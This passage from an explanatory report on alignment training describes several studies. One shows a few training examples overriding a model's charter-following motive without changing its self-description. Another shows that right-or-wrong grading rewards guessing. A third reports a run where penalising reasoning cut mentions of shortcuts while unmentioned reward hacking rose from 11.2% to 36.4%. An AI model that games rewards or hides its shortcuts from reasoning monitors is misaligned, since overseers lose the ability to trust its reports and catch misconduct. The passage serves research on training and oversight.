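An experiment with a different kind of RL had less encouraging results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the documents that Tice and colleagues made. One copy was trained on documents about safe AIs, another on documents about harmful ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

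On the two-option scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. In most of the chat tests, the first two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI safety, however the AI in them behaves, may make the subject more prominent to a model.

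This experiment used about a sixteenth as many synthetic tokens as the original study and added them only after pre-training, so the effect might have lasted better with more tokens or if they had been added earlier. The experiment also can't show whether SFT or RL did more to weaken the effect in the realistic tests.

### The charter and the cheapest crew

Baines and colleagues tested more directly whether later training overrides the documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, and gave the dispatcher two possible motives. One is to follow a charter that does not mention price. Under the charter, a crew must have enough skill and fewer than three runs that week. Among eligible crews, the one with the fewest runs that year has priority, and further rules settle ties. The other motive, called Coin, is to choose the cheapest crew.

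Each model went through three steps:

1. Mid-training on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, documents about dispatchers who seek profit, or unrelated text. General text made up half of the mix in the first two cases.
2. SFT on ordinary instructions.
3. SFT on 8,192 crew assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew.

In the test the two motives pointed to different crews, and the charter's choice cost about one and a half times as much on average. Other versions of the third step replaced 2% of the examples with ones that clearly favoured one motive. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew after 190 million tokens of mid-training documents:

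| Mid-training documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When every example was ambiguous, the model's behaviour depended largely on the documents. But 164 examples favouring profit were enough to reverse the preference of the model trained on documents about the charter. Increasing those documents to a billion tokens raised the figure only from 13% to 17%.

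The prediction loss helps to explain why so few examples had such a large effect. On an ambiguous example, both motives lead to the same crew, so the loss doesn't favour either. On the other 164, a model that follows the charter gives the printed answer a low probability, so its loss is high until it changes. Almost all the information about which motive to use therefore came from these examples, which were 2% of the total.

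The versions trained with and without the 164 examples showed equal knowledge of the charter and described themselves as putting rules before profit about equally often. Asking the model about its values would therefore not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the SFT examples leave out. Here the examples all followed the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five almost perfectly even without the charter documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%.

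Part of the documents' effect came from their worked examples. After ambiguous SFT, a 12-billion-parameter model chose the charter's crew 65% of the time if its documents had included worked examples, 37% if they had only described the rules, and 22% if it had been trained on unrelated text instead. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, SFT on some of the language's rules made models less likely to follow the rules that appeared only in the documents.

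### Replacing the examples with a reward

For RL, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason, so they used Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They ran mid-training on its base model and added the resulting change in weights to the public instruction-tuned version. They then trained the resulting model with GRPO on ambiguous assignments, where acting on either motive would earn the reward.

| Training on ambiguous assignments | Effect of the charter documents |
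|---|---|
| SFT | 34 points more charter choices |
| RL without written reasoning | 8 points more |
| RL with written reasoning | A moderate effect before RL, slightly smaller afterwards |

The SFT figure is uncertain, because the paper's full results show 40% charter choices with the documents and 20% without them, a difference of 20 points. By either figure, the effect was much smaller after RL without reasoning, and the models with and without the charter documents both preferred the cheapest crew.

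The reward didn't favour profit, so the shift needs another explanation. Two are possible, though the experiment tested neither. One is that RL amplifies what a model already does. Even with the charter documents, the model chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew before this training (32% of the time against 26%). The other is that finding the lowest price takes fewer steps than applying the charter, which would matter most when the model can't write down its reasoning.

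Written reasoning may have helped to preserve the charter motive, but the comparison is uneven because the RL run with reasoning lasted 256 steps and the one without it lasted 768. The model with reasoning also didn't follow the charter reliably. It often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in mid-training, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, and here too the model kept the knowledge, but it often didn't act on it.

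The 164 SFT examples, which used the prediction signal, also overrode the documents, and at Anthropic the documents' effect survived RL that rewarded similar conduct. The fall to 8 points therefore doesn't mean that grading generally prevails over prediction. The more consistent pattern is that later training prevails when it clearly favours one motive. When it favoured neither, SFT preserved the earlier motive better than RL without reasoning did, but this comparison comes from one model and one invented task, with a single training run for most conditions.

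### Right-or-wrong marking and guessing

Grading can also encourage unwanted conduct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting that it doesn't know. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

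Their argument is about tests, and developers who want high scores train their models to do well on them. The same calculation applies directly to RL when the reward marks answers the same way. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. It admits ignorance four times and guesses four times, and one guess is right. With GRPO, the right guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven responses get −0.38 each. The advantages add up to +1.5 for guessing and −1.5 for admitting ignorance, so training favors guessing even though three of the four guesses were wrong.

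Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should admit that it doesn't know. A model that is 95% sure would expect 0.5 and should answer.

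In the group of eight, deducting one point for each wrong answer would reverse the two net pushes. Guessing is therefore encouraged by a reward that treats an error and an honest admission of not knowing as equally bad, rather than by grading itself.

Prediction produces false statements for a different reason. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the data contains no errors. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the data well overall, which the prediction loss encourages. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no false statements but would predict the text badly.

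Post-training can correct some errors that a base model learned, such as common misconceptions. When the model never learned a fact, it should admit ignorance, but right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for that. The paper supports this with a calculation and a survey of benchmarks. It doesn't compare models trained with the two marking schemes, so it doesn't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from their rewards.

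### Grading the written reasoning

Many RL systems grade only the model's final answer, not its reasoning, as in the run that produced R1-Zero. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on reward hacking in a small run where training also acted on the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

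Penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can favour shortcuts it doesn't mention. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average because it succeeds 30% of the time, and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning loses 0.5 points. A shortcut then earns 0.5 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't, so training favours the unmentioned shortcut most. A penalty above 0.7 would make the mentioned shortcut worse than an honest attempt, but the unmentioned one would still earn the most.

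Google reports these changes over the run, which wasn't part of any production model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, but the solutions suggested that it was taking more. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although Google analysed an existing run rather than a controlled experiment.

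The case is a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers read that text, or have another model read it, to catch misconduct that a check of the final answer would miss. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start of the run and more than one in three by the end.
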